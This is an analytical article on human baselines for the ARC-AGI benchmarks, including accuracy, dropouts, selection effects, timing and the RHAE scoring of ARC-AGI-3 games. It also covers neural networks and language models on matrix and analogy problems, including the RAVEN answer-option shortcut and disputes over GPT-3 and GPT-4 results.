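The participants' average of 83.8% probably overstates human accuracy on ARC as a whole. The researchers used only training puzzles with a single test grid and an output no larger than 15 by 15 cells. The program that won the 2020 ARC competition solved 57.5% of these 40 puzzles but only about 21% of the competition's hidden puzzles.

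LeGris and colleagues removed this restriction by testing all 800 public puzzles, with about 10 to 12 people on each. Accuracy rose with each attempt:

| | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Up to two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Up to three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Range for three attempts, allowing for dropouts | 73.3% to 77.2% | 55.9% to 68.9% |
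| Puzzles that at least one person solved | 98.8% | 98.8% |

A second attempt raised human accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and a third by only about 4. ARC Prize gives AI systems two attempts, so the fairer human figure for the evaluation puzzles is the two-attempt accuracy of 60.2%, rather than the better-known three-attempt accuracy of 64.2%.

The ranges are wide because many people left early, including 242 of the 946 who received evaluation puzzles. As a result, 13.3% of the evaluation results were missing. People solved 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles for which there are results. When LeGris and colleagues counted every missing result as a failure, the average fell to about 56%, and when they counted every one as a success, it rose to about 69%. The researchers consider both extremes unrealistic, since people also leave because of technical problems or lack of time.

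Individual results varied far more than luck would explain. If everyone had a 64.2% chance of solving each evaluation puzzle, about 11% of people would solve all five and fewer than 1% would solve none. In fact, 34% solved every puzzle they tried and 17% solved none. Dropouts account for some of this, because a perfect score or a zero is more likely on one or two puzzles than on five. But the average seems to combine many people who found the puzzles easy with a smaller group who could not do them, did not understand the task or did not try.

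The two experiments by Ahn and colleagues show how much the setting and the choice of people can matter. Both used the same 75 training puzzles. The 40 people from the university job board, who worked under supervision on a video call, solved 89.5%, while the online workers solved 80.1%. Supervision might explain the gap, but so might the screen layout, because the first group could see the examples while drawing their answers and the online workers had to switch between two screens. The online average also excludes 13 workers who solved ten puzzles or fewer. Even if they had solved none, including them would lower the average only to about 76%.

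### Near-perfect scores

The highest human scores on ARC-AGI-1 are 97% and 98%. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that two people got these scores on the 100 private evaluation puzzles. They missed different puzzles, so together they solved all 100.

Chollet and colleagues treat scores above 97% as typical of people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution". A sample of two people is far too small to estimate how common such scores are, although it can establish that they are possible.

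Another human figure of 98% seems to have a different origin. In the post that launched ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) listed 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for a "human panel" and noted that this came from the public evaluation puzzles, not the private ones that the two people took. LeGris and colleagues had found that, for 97.8% of the public evaluation puzzles, at least one person solved the puzzle within two attempts. The 98% is probably this number rounded, which would make it the share of puzzles that at least one person solved, not any individual's score.

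### The San Diego tests for ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize had no official human results collected under consistent conditions for ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles, so it organized tests for the next version. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 members of the public came to a conference room for 515 sessions, with up to 34 people working at a time. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and succeeded in 8,277, or 62%. Chollet and colleagues counted viewing a grid for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked at a puzzle for ten seconds and moved on counted as failing it.

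Participants' results had no clear relationship to their occupation, programming experience, mathematical background or self-rated skill at puzzles. Chollet and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialized knowledge. But people who reason well tend to be better at mathematics, so the lack of a clear relationship with mathematical background is also slight evidence against the puzzles measuring fluid reasoning. A relationship may exist but have been missed, because self-ratings are crude and people attempted only about 33 grids each.

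### How hard puzzles pass the two-person bar by luck

Some very hard puzzles will pass ARC Prize's two-person bar by luck. Suppose, as before, that one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it:

- The chance that nobody solves it is (8/9)<sup>9</sup>, or 34.6%.
- The chance that exactly one person does is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)<sup>8</sup>, or 39.0%.
- The chance that two or more do is whatever remains, or 26.4%.

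The puzzles that pass would also look easier than they are, because ARC Prize would be keeping only the ones whose testers happened to do well. Here is the same calculation for puzzles of different difficulty, again with nine testers:

| People who can solve the puzzle | Chance that it passes | Average success rate in testing if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 24% |
| 11% (one in nine) | 26% | 26% |
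| 25% | 70% | 32% |
| 50% | 98% | 51% |

If a puzzle that 11% of people can solve passes, it will seem that 26% can solve it. New testers would do worse on it than the original ones did.

The effect on the overall average is probably small, unless a large share of the candidates were this hard. If 70% of people could solve each of 300 candidate puzzles and 11% could solve each of another 100, nearly all of the easier puzzles would pass, along with about 26 of the hard ones. The surviving puzzles would average 66% in the test results, compared with a true average of 65%. Removing the other hard puzzles has a much larger effect, because it raises the true average from 55% for all 400 candidates to 65%.

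Luck has a greater effect on the claim that people can solve every puzzle. In this example, 8% of the puzzles that pass the bar are ones that only one person in nine can solve. The bar can also reject reasonable puzzles, since a puzzle that a quarter of people can solve has a 30% chance of failing.

### Reconciling the ARC-AGI-2 figures

At least six figures for human performance on ARC-AGI-2 are in circulation, and they differ mainly in what they count:

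| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | puzzles that at least two people solved, fully or in part | puzzles that ARC Prize kept |
| 75% | people who solved a puzzle, averaged over puzzles | people who tried that puzzle |
| 66% | successful attempts at the final puzzles | all attempts at them |
| 62% | successful attempts at all candidates, including rejected ones | all attempts at them |
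| 60% | average result in the launch post | semi-private evaluation puzzles |
| 53% or lower | about 4.8 people who solved each puzzle | at least nine people who tried it |

The 100% reflects the selection rule. The 75% and the 66% can both be right, because the number of people who tried each puzzle varied from two to ten. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it. The success rates of 100% and 50% average to 75%, but only 7 of the 12 attempts (58%) succeeded. An earlier version of the paper by Chollet and colleagues described the 66% as the share of puzzles that the average test taker solved. That would be a third kind of average, in which each person counts equally.

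The 60% is lower partly because it covers different puzzles. According to the notes in ARC Prize's launch post, it applies to the semi-private evaluation set, the 120 hidden puzzles used for the public leaderboard. The 75% and 66% seem to also include the public training set, where ARC Prize put the puzzles that most people solved easily. The 60% also dates from March 2025, before the last test session.

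The LessWrong estimate of 53% or lower is for the semi-private puzzles too. It is the average number of people who solved each puzzle (about 4.8, as read from a chart) divided by the average number who tried it (nine or ten, according to a summary by Chollet and colleagues).

The 53% estimate may be too low, because "nine or ten" may count attempts at grids rather than people. The 13,405 attempts average 9.5 for each of the 1,417 puzzles listed in the summary, but about a third of the puzzles had more than one test grid, and someone who tried both grids of a puzzle made two attempts. Dividing by the 1,848 grids gives 7.3 attempts per grid. If the chart also counts the people who solved each grid, the success rate is 4.8 out of 7.3, or 66%. This figure is uncertain because it assumes that the semi-private puzzles received as many attempts as the other candidates. Still, it suggests that 53%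 is a cautious estimate, and an average of about 60% is consistent with all of the evidence.

The launch post also gave an average of 64.2% for ARC-AGI-1, slightly higher than its average for ARC-AGI-2. LeGris and colleagues found that result with three attempts, but the post describes its scores as based on two. With two attempts, the average was 60.2%, almost the same as on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is probably still the harder test, because the people who took it in San Diego had much more reason to try.

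### Solution times

Published solution times conflict even more than the accuracy figures. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The studies themselves report quite different times:

| Puzzles | Time before the first edit | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 40 training puzzles | 36 seconds (average) | 3 min 6 s (average) |
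| ARC-AGI-1, all training puzzles | – | 4 min 19 s per attempt (average) |
| ARC-AGI-1, all public evaluation puzzles | – | 6 min 39 s per attempt (average) |
| ARC-AGI-1, 75 training puzzles, supervised | 22 seconds (average) | – |
| The same 75 puzzles, online | 25 seconds (median) | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 candidates | – | 2 min 18 s (median) |

The 30-second figure for ARC-AGI-1 is close to the time people spend looking at a puzzle before they start to draw, not the time they need to finish it. The 300-second figure for ARC-AGI-2 is nearly twice the average of 2.7 minutes that Chollet and colleagues report. The claim that ARC-AGI-2 puzzles take people ten times as long therefore has little support.

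The measured times were shorter on the harder test, probably because the conditions differed. Online workers had a fixed number of puzzles with no time limit on any of them, and had to write a description for each. In San Diego, people had 90 minutes and earned more by solving more puzzles. Times are easier to compare within one study, and LeGris and colleagues found that people spent longer on the evaluation puzzles than on the training puzzles but solved fewer of them.

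Speed is most informative when accuracy is near its maximum. In the supervised experiment by Ahn and colleagues, participants solved 24 of the 75 puzzles without a failure. Those puzzles can't be ranked by accuracy, but the average time before the first edit varied among them by up to 44 seconds.

Whether faster people are also better solvers is less clear. In San Diego, people who solved more puzzles per minute also solved a larger share of those they tried, but this correlation is partly automatic because solving more puzzles raises both measures. Suppose two people each try 30 puzzles in 90 minutes, and one solves 20 while the other solves 10. The first has solved twice as many per minute, although both averaged three minutes per puzzle. The average time people spent on the puzzles they solved would be a better measure of speed.

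ARC Prize compares humans with AI systems by cost instead of time. In its launch post, it put the human cost at $17 per puzzle, based on what it paid participants, but estimated that people could do the work for $2 to $5. The $17 figure partly reflects the fees needed to get people to attend in person.

### Motivation and fatigue

How researchers pay participants affects how long it is worth persisting with a hard puzzle. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, participants earned a $1 bonus if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and adequately described its rule. Each participant had five puzzles, so solving and describing one more added about 20 cents to their expected pay. The other $10 did not depend on correct answers, so participants who wanted to maximize their hourly pay had a reason to finish quickly.

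Participants in San Diego earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, and their time was limited. The median successful attempt took 2.2 minutes, so someone facing a puzzle that might take ten minutes could expect to earn more by skipping it, as long as easier ones remained. Some failures in the data are probably sensible decisions to move on. None of these studies varied the pay for the same puzzles, so the size of this effect is unknown.

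Long sessions may also reduce accuracy. The online workers in Ahn and colleagues' study spent up to two hours on puzzles in random order, and as they went on, they started drawing sooner but did slightly worse. The researchers scored each puzzle from 1 (solved on the first attempt) to 4 (never solved), and the average score worsened by about 0.4 over the full set of 75. The people who sped up most were not clearly the ones whose accuracy fell most, so haste does not fully explain the decline. Tiredness or boredom may have contributed.

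There is also no sign in these results that practice on earlier ARC puzzles helped people with later ones, whereas practice on matrix problems produces large gains. This is consistent with almost every ARC puzzle having a new rule, although fatigue could have hidden a small benefit.

### Choosing a figure for human performance

The argument for using the average score as a baseline is that it describes individual people taking the test, so it is the natural comparison for a single AI system. With two attempts, people average about 60% on both ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and ARC-AGI-2. The main objection is that the average includes people who gave up or hardly tried. LeGris and colleagues describe their average as "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at the pay they offered, and they expect it to change with better pay or a different sample.

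They consider solvability a more lasting measure because it reflects what people can do and depends less on how hard each of them tried. If random internet workers can solve nearly every puzzle between them, the puzzles are within human ability. But the share of puzzles solved by at least one person rises with the number of people tested. A puzzle that 5% of people can solve has a 40% chance of being solved by at least one person in a group of ten, and 99% in a group of 100. A fair comparison would also combine the results of many AI systems. In the 2020 ARC competition, for example, the best single program solved 20% of the private puzzles, while all the entries together solved 49%.

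A strong individual's score avoids both problems. Machines do not get bored, so it seems reasonable to compare them with a capable person who takes the test seriously. For ARC-AGI-1, that score is 97% or 98%, though it comes from only two people. The San Diego study has no equivalent score for ARC-AGI-2 because participants had too little time to work through a full evaluation set.

If a report gives only one human figure, the average is the best choice, provided the report also states the puzzle set and the number of attempts. An AI system that scores 70% on ARC-AGI-2 has probably outperformed the average paid volunteer in San Diego. We don't know whether it has matched a good solver who has an afternoon to work on the puzzles, because nobody has published a score for such a solver.

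## Human learning on the interactive ARC games

The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so players must learn how each one works to finish it. ARC Prize had members of the public play the games and recorded every action, which produced the first human baseline in the ARC series that covers learning as well as accuracy. Players completed every level in fewer than half of the attempts at the public games. An AI score of 100% still counts as human level, because the scoring compares AI systems only with people who completed the same level.

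### The San Francisco study

In April 2026, ARC Prize published results from 458 people who attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3*, dated six days later, reports 486 participants. ARC Prize gave the base payment as about $130 in April and $115 in September. Both figures may be right for different sessions, since *ARC-AGI-3* gives a range of $115 to $140. Participants also earned $5 for each game they finished.

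The participants varied in age, education, income and line of work. ARC Prize neither chose them for their skill at puzzles nor tried to match the general population, and it calls the group for each game a "small uncontrolled panel". Participants did not know that ARC Prize was running the sessions or that AI systems would take the same test. They knew only that they should try to win and which actions were available, and the AI systems are told the same.

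About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt but could restart the current level. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. Limiting people to one attempt matters because they improve so much with practice. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), which covers an early online release of three games, persistent players eventually found the shortest possible route through every level, but by then they were relying on memory rather than learning the game.

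ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games and kept 135. A game qualified only if at least two people had each completed every level. ARC Prize dropped the games that fell short or sent them back for revision. As with the static puzzles, some hard games will have passed by luck, especially since revised versions got another chance.

ARC Prize also excluded sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort, apparently to collect more bonuses. It counted play as an attempt only if it involved more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. Taken literally, this definition leaves out people who gave up almost at once and people who were still stuck when time ran out. Leaving out either group would make the games look easier than they were.

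### How many people finished

ARC Prize published completion figures for the 25 public games. Here are seven of them:

| Game | Levels | Players | Finished every level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lf52 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

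Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The figure rises to 45% without the game lp85, which had many players because ARC Prize had included it in an early preview. In 15 of the 25 games, more than half of the players failed to finish, yet all 25 count as solvable.

With so few players, the figure for any one game is rough. The 95% confidence interval is 2% to 48% for sp80 and 69% to 100% for r11l. The intervals don't overlap, so sp80 is harder for people than r11l, but there are too few data to tell whether one person in three or one in 20 could finish sp80.

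The 42% full-completion rate excludes partial progress. People completed 1,614 levels, about 63% of those in the games they tried. In bp35, only two of the 14 players completed all nine levels, but at least ten completed six or more.

Some of the people who failed might have succeeded if they had kept going. The median unsuccessful attempt in the whole study lasted 5.9 minutes, though 20 were allowed. Moving on was often sensible, because an easier game paid the same $5. As with the static puzzles, the completion rate therefore reflects motivation as well as ability.

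ARC Prize designed the 110 private games, which it uses for official AI scores and its competition, to be significantly harder than the public games for both people and AI systems. It has said that at least two people finished each private game, but the average completion rate is probably below 42%.

These figures are lower than early reports implied. In 2025, ARC Prize wrote of the three preview games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) that "most humans beat the games". In the San Francisco study, people finished these games in 16 of 33 attempts. The online players had chosen to play for fun, and some may have practised anonymously before logging in. ARC Prize recognized this at the time and did not use their results for scoring.

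### How RHAE works

ARC Prize scores AI systems by Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). An action is a key press or click that the system sends to the game. Reasoning, running code and other steps outside the game are free. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the calculation:

1. For each completed level, divide the human baseline by the number of actions the AI system took, and square the result. The baseline is the median count among the people who completed that level.
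2. If the result is above 1.15, reduce it to 1.15. A level the system did not complete scores zero.
3. Average the level scores within each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on.
4. Limit the game score to the weighted share of levels completed.
5. Average the scores of all the games.

Suppose an AI system plays an invented game with three levels:

| Level | Human baseline | AI system's actions | Squared ratio | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
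|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.07. Dividing by the total weight of 6 gives a game score of 84.5%. If the system had never completed level 3, the first two levels would have given it 3.15 out of 6, or 52.5%. But those levels carry half the weight, so the limit in step 4 would reduce its score to 50%.

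ARC Prize's descriptions of step 2 are inconsistent. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, so a level could score up to 132%. Under that rule, the score in the example would rise to 87.4%. But the text beside the equation and the scoring documentation both give 115% as the maximum for a level. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on the games, describes the rule the same way.

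*ARC-AGI-3* explains the unusual features of its scoring. Squaring is meant to penalize systems that try actions almost blindly until something works. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier, while even random play sometimes completes the first level. Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating the score. In vc33, for example, level 6 takes people about 50 actions and level 1 fewer than five.

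ARC Prize modelled RHAE on Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that compares a robot's route with the shortest one. ARC Prize also squared the ratio, which the original measure does not do, to penalise inefficiency more heavily.

### The April 2026 revision

When the games came out in March 2026, the baseline was the performance of the second-best of ten first-time players. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize skipped the best player so that an exceptional run wouldn't set the standard. The score for each level could not exceed 100%, so being faster than the baseline earned nothing extra.

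Three weeks later, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player as the baseline on each level, partly to reduce the effect of lucky choices. It also raised the limit on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, someone could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100% for the game. In the three-level example, the AI system would have scored 82% under the old limit, because it would have received no extra credit for its quick first level.

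The higher limit lets a player make up for a small lapse. Someone who beats the baseline by at least 7% on the first two levels can now take about 8% more actions than the baseline on the third and still score 100%. ARC Prize's chart for the game re86 shows the same pattern, with four of the five people who finished scoring 100% and the fifth scoring 89%.

ARC Prize reported that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. So small a rise is plausible for AI systems, which were then scoring below 1%, but surprising for people. For example, if five people complete a level in 20, 24, 40, 60 and 90 actions, their average score rises from 52% under the old rules to 79% under the new ones. Real players' action counts may have varied less, but ARC Prize did not explain how it calculated the human figure.

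The new baseline is the same as the old one on levels that only two or three people completed. With three people, the second-best player is also the median. With two, ARC Prize uses the slower player, who is also the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight, so the baseline for that level stayed the same and only the limit on its score changed.

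### Objections to the baseline

Critics object that the median leaves out everyone who failed. In re86, at least ten people completed each of the first two levels, eight completed level 6 and five completed level 8. The baseline therefore comes from a smaller and probably more able group as the levels get harder. In sp80, only two of 12 people completed the last level, which makes up 29% of the game's score, and its baseline is the result of the slower of the two.

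ARC Prize says that the median reflects "typical proficient human performance", which is fair if readers take "proficient" to exclude people who failed the level. Including those people would be awkward because they have no action count for the level. If they were ranked as slower than everyone who finished, the median player in at least 15 of the 25 public games would be someone who failed, and the last levels of those games would have no baseline. It would be simpler to publish the completion rate next to the score.

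The published level counts also allow an estimate of how an average participant would score under the rules for AI systems. A participant's score on a game cannot exceed their weighted share of completed levels. In the 24 public games other than lp85, that limit averages between 60% and 63%; the exact figure is unknown because ARC Prize lists the levels completed only for the top ten players of each game. The actual average score must be lower, since many of those who finished took more actions than the median. An AI system that scores 60% on the public games therefore probably did better than a typical participant, although it is well short of the official human level.

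The claim that accompanied the launch was that people could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. As The Decoder pointed out, the two figures are on different scales, the first being solvability and the second RHAE. On the RHAE scale, people would have scored something like 50%, still far above the AI systems.

Another complaint is that people who sign up for paid puzzle sessions are not typical of the population. They may enjoy puzzles more than most, and they all had 90 minutes to spare for a trip to a test centre. ARC Prize replies that it did not select participants for puzzle-solving experience or ability, but participants still selected themselves by turning up. The direction of the bias is unclear, because a fee of more than $100 attracts people who want the money as well as people who like puzzles. Still, the completion rate of 42% is hard to reconcile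 with the idea that ARC Prize recruited experts.

The squared penalty makes scores below 100% hard to interpret. An AI system that completes all six levels of a game with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 29%, even though it learned only half the game. A human participant who took twice the median number of actions on every level would also score 25%, despite finishing a game that most people may have failed.

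*ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring as a way to separate systems that play almost as efficiently as people from those that are much less efficient. Squaring does this, but it also pushes weak systems' scores close to zero, so early progress is hard to see. A system that cut its actions from ten times the baseline to five times would raise its score only from 1% to 4%.

ARC Prize also stops an AI system that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It argued that this has a negligible effect on scores, since completing the level at that point would earn only 4%. But a player has to complete each level to reach the next, so a system stopped on level 2 can't attempt the later levels, which have most of the weight. The people in San Francisco had a time limit but no limit on actions, so someone who started slowly could continue and do well on later levels.

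A system gains very little extra score by beating people. It reaches the maximum for a level by using about 7% fewer actions than the median person, and using half as many does not raise the score further. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that without this limit, one accidental shortcut could dominate the average. If the baseline is 20 actions and a system finds a trick that takes two, its ratio is 10 before squaring. The limit suits a test of whether AI has caught up with people, but the score cannot show how far a system has surpassed them. Action counts can show this, as when ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline on average.

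### Whether action counts measure learning speed

ARC Prize explained in 2025 that players use actions for exploration, which is trying things to find out how the game works, and for execution, which is carrying out a plan. RHAE counts both kinds of action together. Comparing a player's total with the shortest route through a level gives a rough idea of how much was exploration, because a player who already knew everything would need only the actions on that route.

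RHAE is more sensitive to exploration on short levels than on long ones. Suppose the shortest route takes 30 actions, and player A completes the level in 40 and player B in 60. If A's count is the baseline, B scores 44%. If the shortest route instead takes 300 actions and the players need 310 and 330, each still takes the same number of extra actions (10 for A and 30 for B), but B scores 88%. Subtracting the length of the shortest route from every count would avoid this. It would not isolate learning completely, since people also waste actions through careless mistakes and poor planning.

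The evidence that planning matters comes from an AI system. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which a language model writes a program that imitates the game. The model can then try out thousands of moves inside the program without their counting as actions. The researchers removed the planning tools and compared the two versions on level 5 of ls20, where the player has to alter a symbol to match a target before running out of energy. The version without the tools began the level with a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded so far, but it took 233 actions to complete the level, while the full version took 65.

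This is one level played by one model, but the same thing should happen to people in a milder form. Someone may understand a maze perfectly and still walk into a dead end because they cannot hold the whole route in mind. The participants had no scratch paper and could not run code. Liu and colleagues' think-aloud study found that players can still need many actions after they have understood a level's main mechanisms. Zeng and colleagues report that their harness, with the model Claude Fable 5, completed all 183 public levels using 57% of the total actions humans used. Part of that advantage probably comes from planning, which does not count as actions, rather than from faster learning.

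People also had little reason to economize on actions. ARC Prize paid them for finishing games in timed sessions, and pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker than thinking. Some participants did restart levels to find a more efficient solution. If ARC Prize had offered a bonus for using fewer actions, the human baseline would probably have been a lower number of actions, which would be harder for AI systems to beat.

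People may also seem to learn the games faster partly because of better vision, since they see a coloured picture and can recognize at a glance what moved. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of characters instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and people no longer had the advantage in number of actions that they had in the original games. The copies could not be exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial.

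An action count is therefore best understood as the amount of interaction someone needed to finish a level. It is a reasonable measure of learning speed when two players see the same thing and can plan equally well, which is closer to true of two people than of a person and an AI system with a code interpreter. However, a system that stumbles on the answer after thousands of random moves will score close to zero.

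### Progress from level to level

ARC Prize plots each person's progress as a line that rises one step for each level completed and stays flat while the player takes actions without completing a level. A long flat stretch early on, followed by quick steps, suggests that the player struggled to understand the game and then reused what they had learned. Longer levels also produce longer flat stretches, so a player who needs ten times as many actions on level 6 of vc33 as on level 1 has not necessarily become a slower learner.

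People get stuck at different points in different games. In cd82, eight of the 11 players completed all six levels, and the other three completed two at most. ARC Prize interprets this as a difficult start, after which the rest of the game is manageable. In lf52, the difficulty came at the end. Four people completed all ten levels, and another four completed nine but failed the last, evidently because they could not work it out or did not have time.

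Averaging these lines can make people appear to learn when they haven't. If five people always need 20 actions per level and another five always need 60, the average on the first level is 40. If the slower five then quit, the average on the second level is 20, although nobody has become faster. A fair measure would follow the same people from level to level and compare their actions with the shortest route through each one. ARC Prize has released all 342 recordings, so researchers can make that comparison for the public games.

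## AI systems on matrix problems

In 2019, a neural network scored higher than college students on a large set of computer-generated matrix problems. Two years later, other researchers showed that a version of the same network could do about as well without being given the matrices. Language models have since scored higher than people too, and researchers have also disputed those results.

### Rules left out of training

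Raven's tests have only a few dozen problems each, far too few to train a neural network. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) therefore wrote a program that generates similar problems. It builds each problem from one to four combinations of a rule, an object and a feature. Combining "progression", "shape" and "colour", for example, gives a matrix in which the shapes get steadily darker. There are 29 possible combinations, so the researchers could keep some out of training and use them only in the test. A network that has learned what a progression is should recognize one in the darkness of shapes, even if it has only seen progressions in their size.

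Their best network trained on 1.2 million problems. Each problem had eight answer options, so guessing would give 12.5%.

| What was new in the test | Score on familiar kinds of problem | Score on the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Only the individual problems | 63% | 63% |
| Shades and sizes in between the familiar ones | 79% | 64% |
| Pairs of familiar combinations | 64% | 42% |
| Single combinations | 63% | 19% |
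| Shades and sizes beyond the familiar range | 69% | 17% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59% | 12.5% |

The network could partly recombine what it had learned, but that did not include rules it could apply to every feature. Barrett and colleagues thought that a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes, but they did not test this.

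They also declined to publish a human baseline, which they considered misleading because people take such a test without specific training. In informal trials, people with a lot of experience with the problems could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer them all.

Irrelevant detail made the problems harder for the network, which scored 78% when features that followed no rule stayed the same and 63% when they varied at random. Another network, which saw only the eight answer options and not the matrix, scored 22%. Guessing would average 12.5%, so the options themselves contained clues to the answer.

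### The RAVEN shortcut

The same weakness was much worse in RAVEN, a set of 70,000 generated problems that Chi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019. Its human baseline came from college students in a psychology department's volunteer pool, who received only problems with easily visible features. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives the human score as 81.4%, while other papers usually quote about 84%. A network called CoPINet scored above 90% later in 2019.

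Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network could reach such a score with the trick that works on many printed matrix tests, picking the option with the most common features. RAVEN's program made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right answer. Suppose the right answer is a large black square:

| Option | Shape | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | circle | large | black |
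| 2 | square | small | black |
| 3 | square | large | white |
| 4 | square | large | black |
| 5 | triangle | large | black |
| 6 | square | medium | black |
| 7 | pentagon | large | black |
| 8 | square | large | grey |

Five of the eight options are squares, six are large and six are black, and only option 4 is all three. A network that trains on tens of thousands of problems with this flaw will learn to choose the option that combines the most common features. When Hu and colleagues retrained CoPINet on the options alone, without the matrices, it still scored above 90%.

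They repaired the set by generating the options in steps. If the right answer is a large black square, the program first copies it with one feature changed, which might give a large black circle. It then copies both with a second feature changed, and copies all four with a third. The eight options are every combination of square or circle, large or small, and black or white. Each value appears four times, so a solver can't find the answer by picking the most common values.

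On the repaired set, I-RAVEN, the network that was not given the matrices fell to roughly chance. The normal version of CoPINet, which was given them, scored below 50%, so its above-human result had depended on the flaw. Later networks passed 90% on I-RAVEN as well, this time by using the matrices, but only after training on many problems with the same few rules. The students were also tested with the flawed answer options, so their score may be too high for the repaired set.

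*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* still uses the original RAVEN set for its 140 picture problems, so a language model could in principle find the answers by comparing the options.

### GPT-3 and the undergraduates

Language models changed the question, because nobody had trained them specifically on matrix problems. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, which could read only text, on matrices made of digits. Here is a problem of the same kind:

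| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 1 | 5 2 | 5 3 |
| 8 3 | 8 4 | 8 5 |
| 2 6 | 2 7 | ? |

The first digit stays the same across each row and the second goes up by one, so the answer is 2 8. Other problems combined up to three rules or used logical rules, such as one in which a cell contains every digit found in the other two. Webb and colleagues modelled the rules on those of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices.

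GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 undergraduates on every type of problem, although the best student solved them all. When GPT-3 and the students had to write the answer themselves, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds. If the students had solved 70% of the problems, for example, GPT-3 would have solved about 81%. Its advantage was larger when both could choose from a list of options.

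GPT-3 also tended to struggle with the same kinds of problem as the students, with a correlation of 0.39 across 32 kinds. Webb and colleagues suggested that training on so much text might have forced it to develop mechanisms like those behind human analogies, but they also thought its intelligence might be fundamentally different from human intelligence.

### The dispute over altered problems

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that nobody could rule out that GPT-3's training data contained similar problems. As another explanation for why GPT-3 did worse on problems that people find hard, they suggested that people may publish fewer solutions to those problems, which would leave a language model with fewer examples to learn from.

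Hodel and West's experiment used letter-string problems, another of Webb and colleagues' tests. In these problems, if *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should become *i j k m*. Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order above each problem and changed the step from one letter to two. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 undergraduates continued to do well.

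*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), a reply by the original researchers, argues that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. The solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. When GPT-4 was able to run code, it used code to look up the positions, and its accuracy on 120 problems was about the same as people's. Without code, it did significantly worse than people.

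This reply is convincing for letter strings because the code supplied only the positions, and GPT-4 still had to find the rule. Webb and colleagues also pointed out that they had invented the digit matrices for their study, so GPT-3 could not have memorized them.

Later in 2024, however, a different alteration caused trouble on the matrices themselves. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved the blank from the bottom right to a random cell. In a separate version, they left the blank in place and replaced the digits with symbols. They tested about 300 people, each on one version:

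| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 scored about 10 points higher than people when the blank was in the usual place, but 29 points lower when the blank was moved. This is a failure of measurement invariance, since moving the blank made the problems much harder for the models but not for people. Whether GPT-4 counts as "above human" therefore depends on a detail of the layout that is unrelated to the rules.

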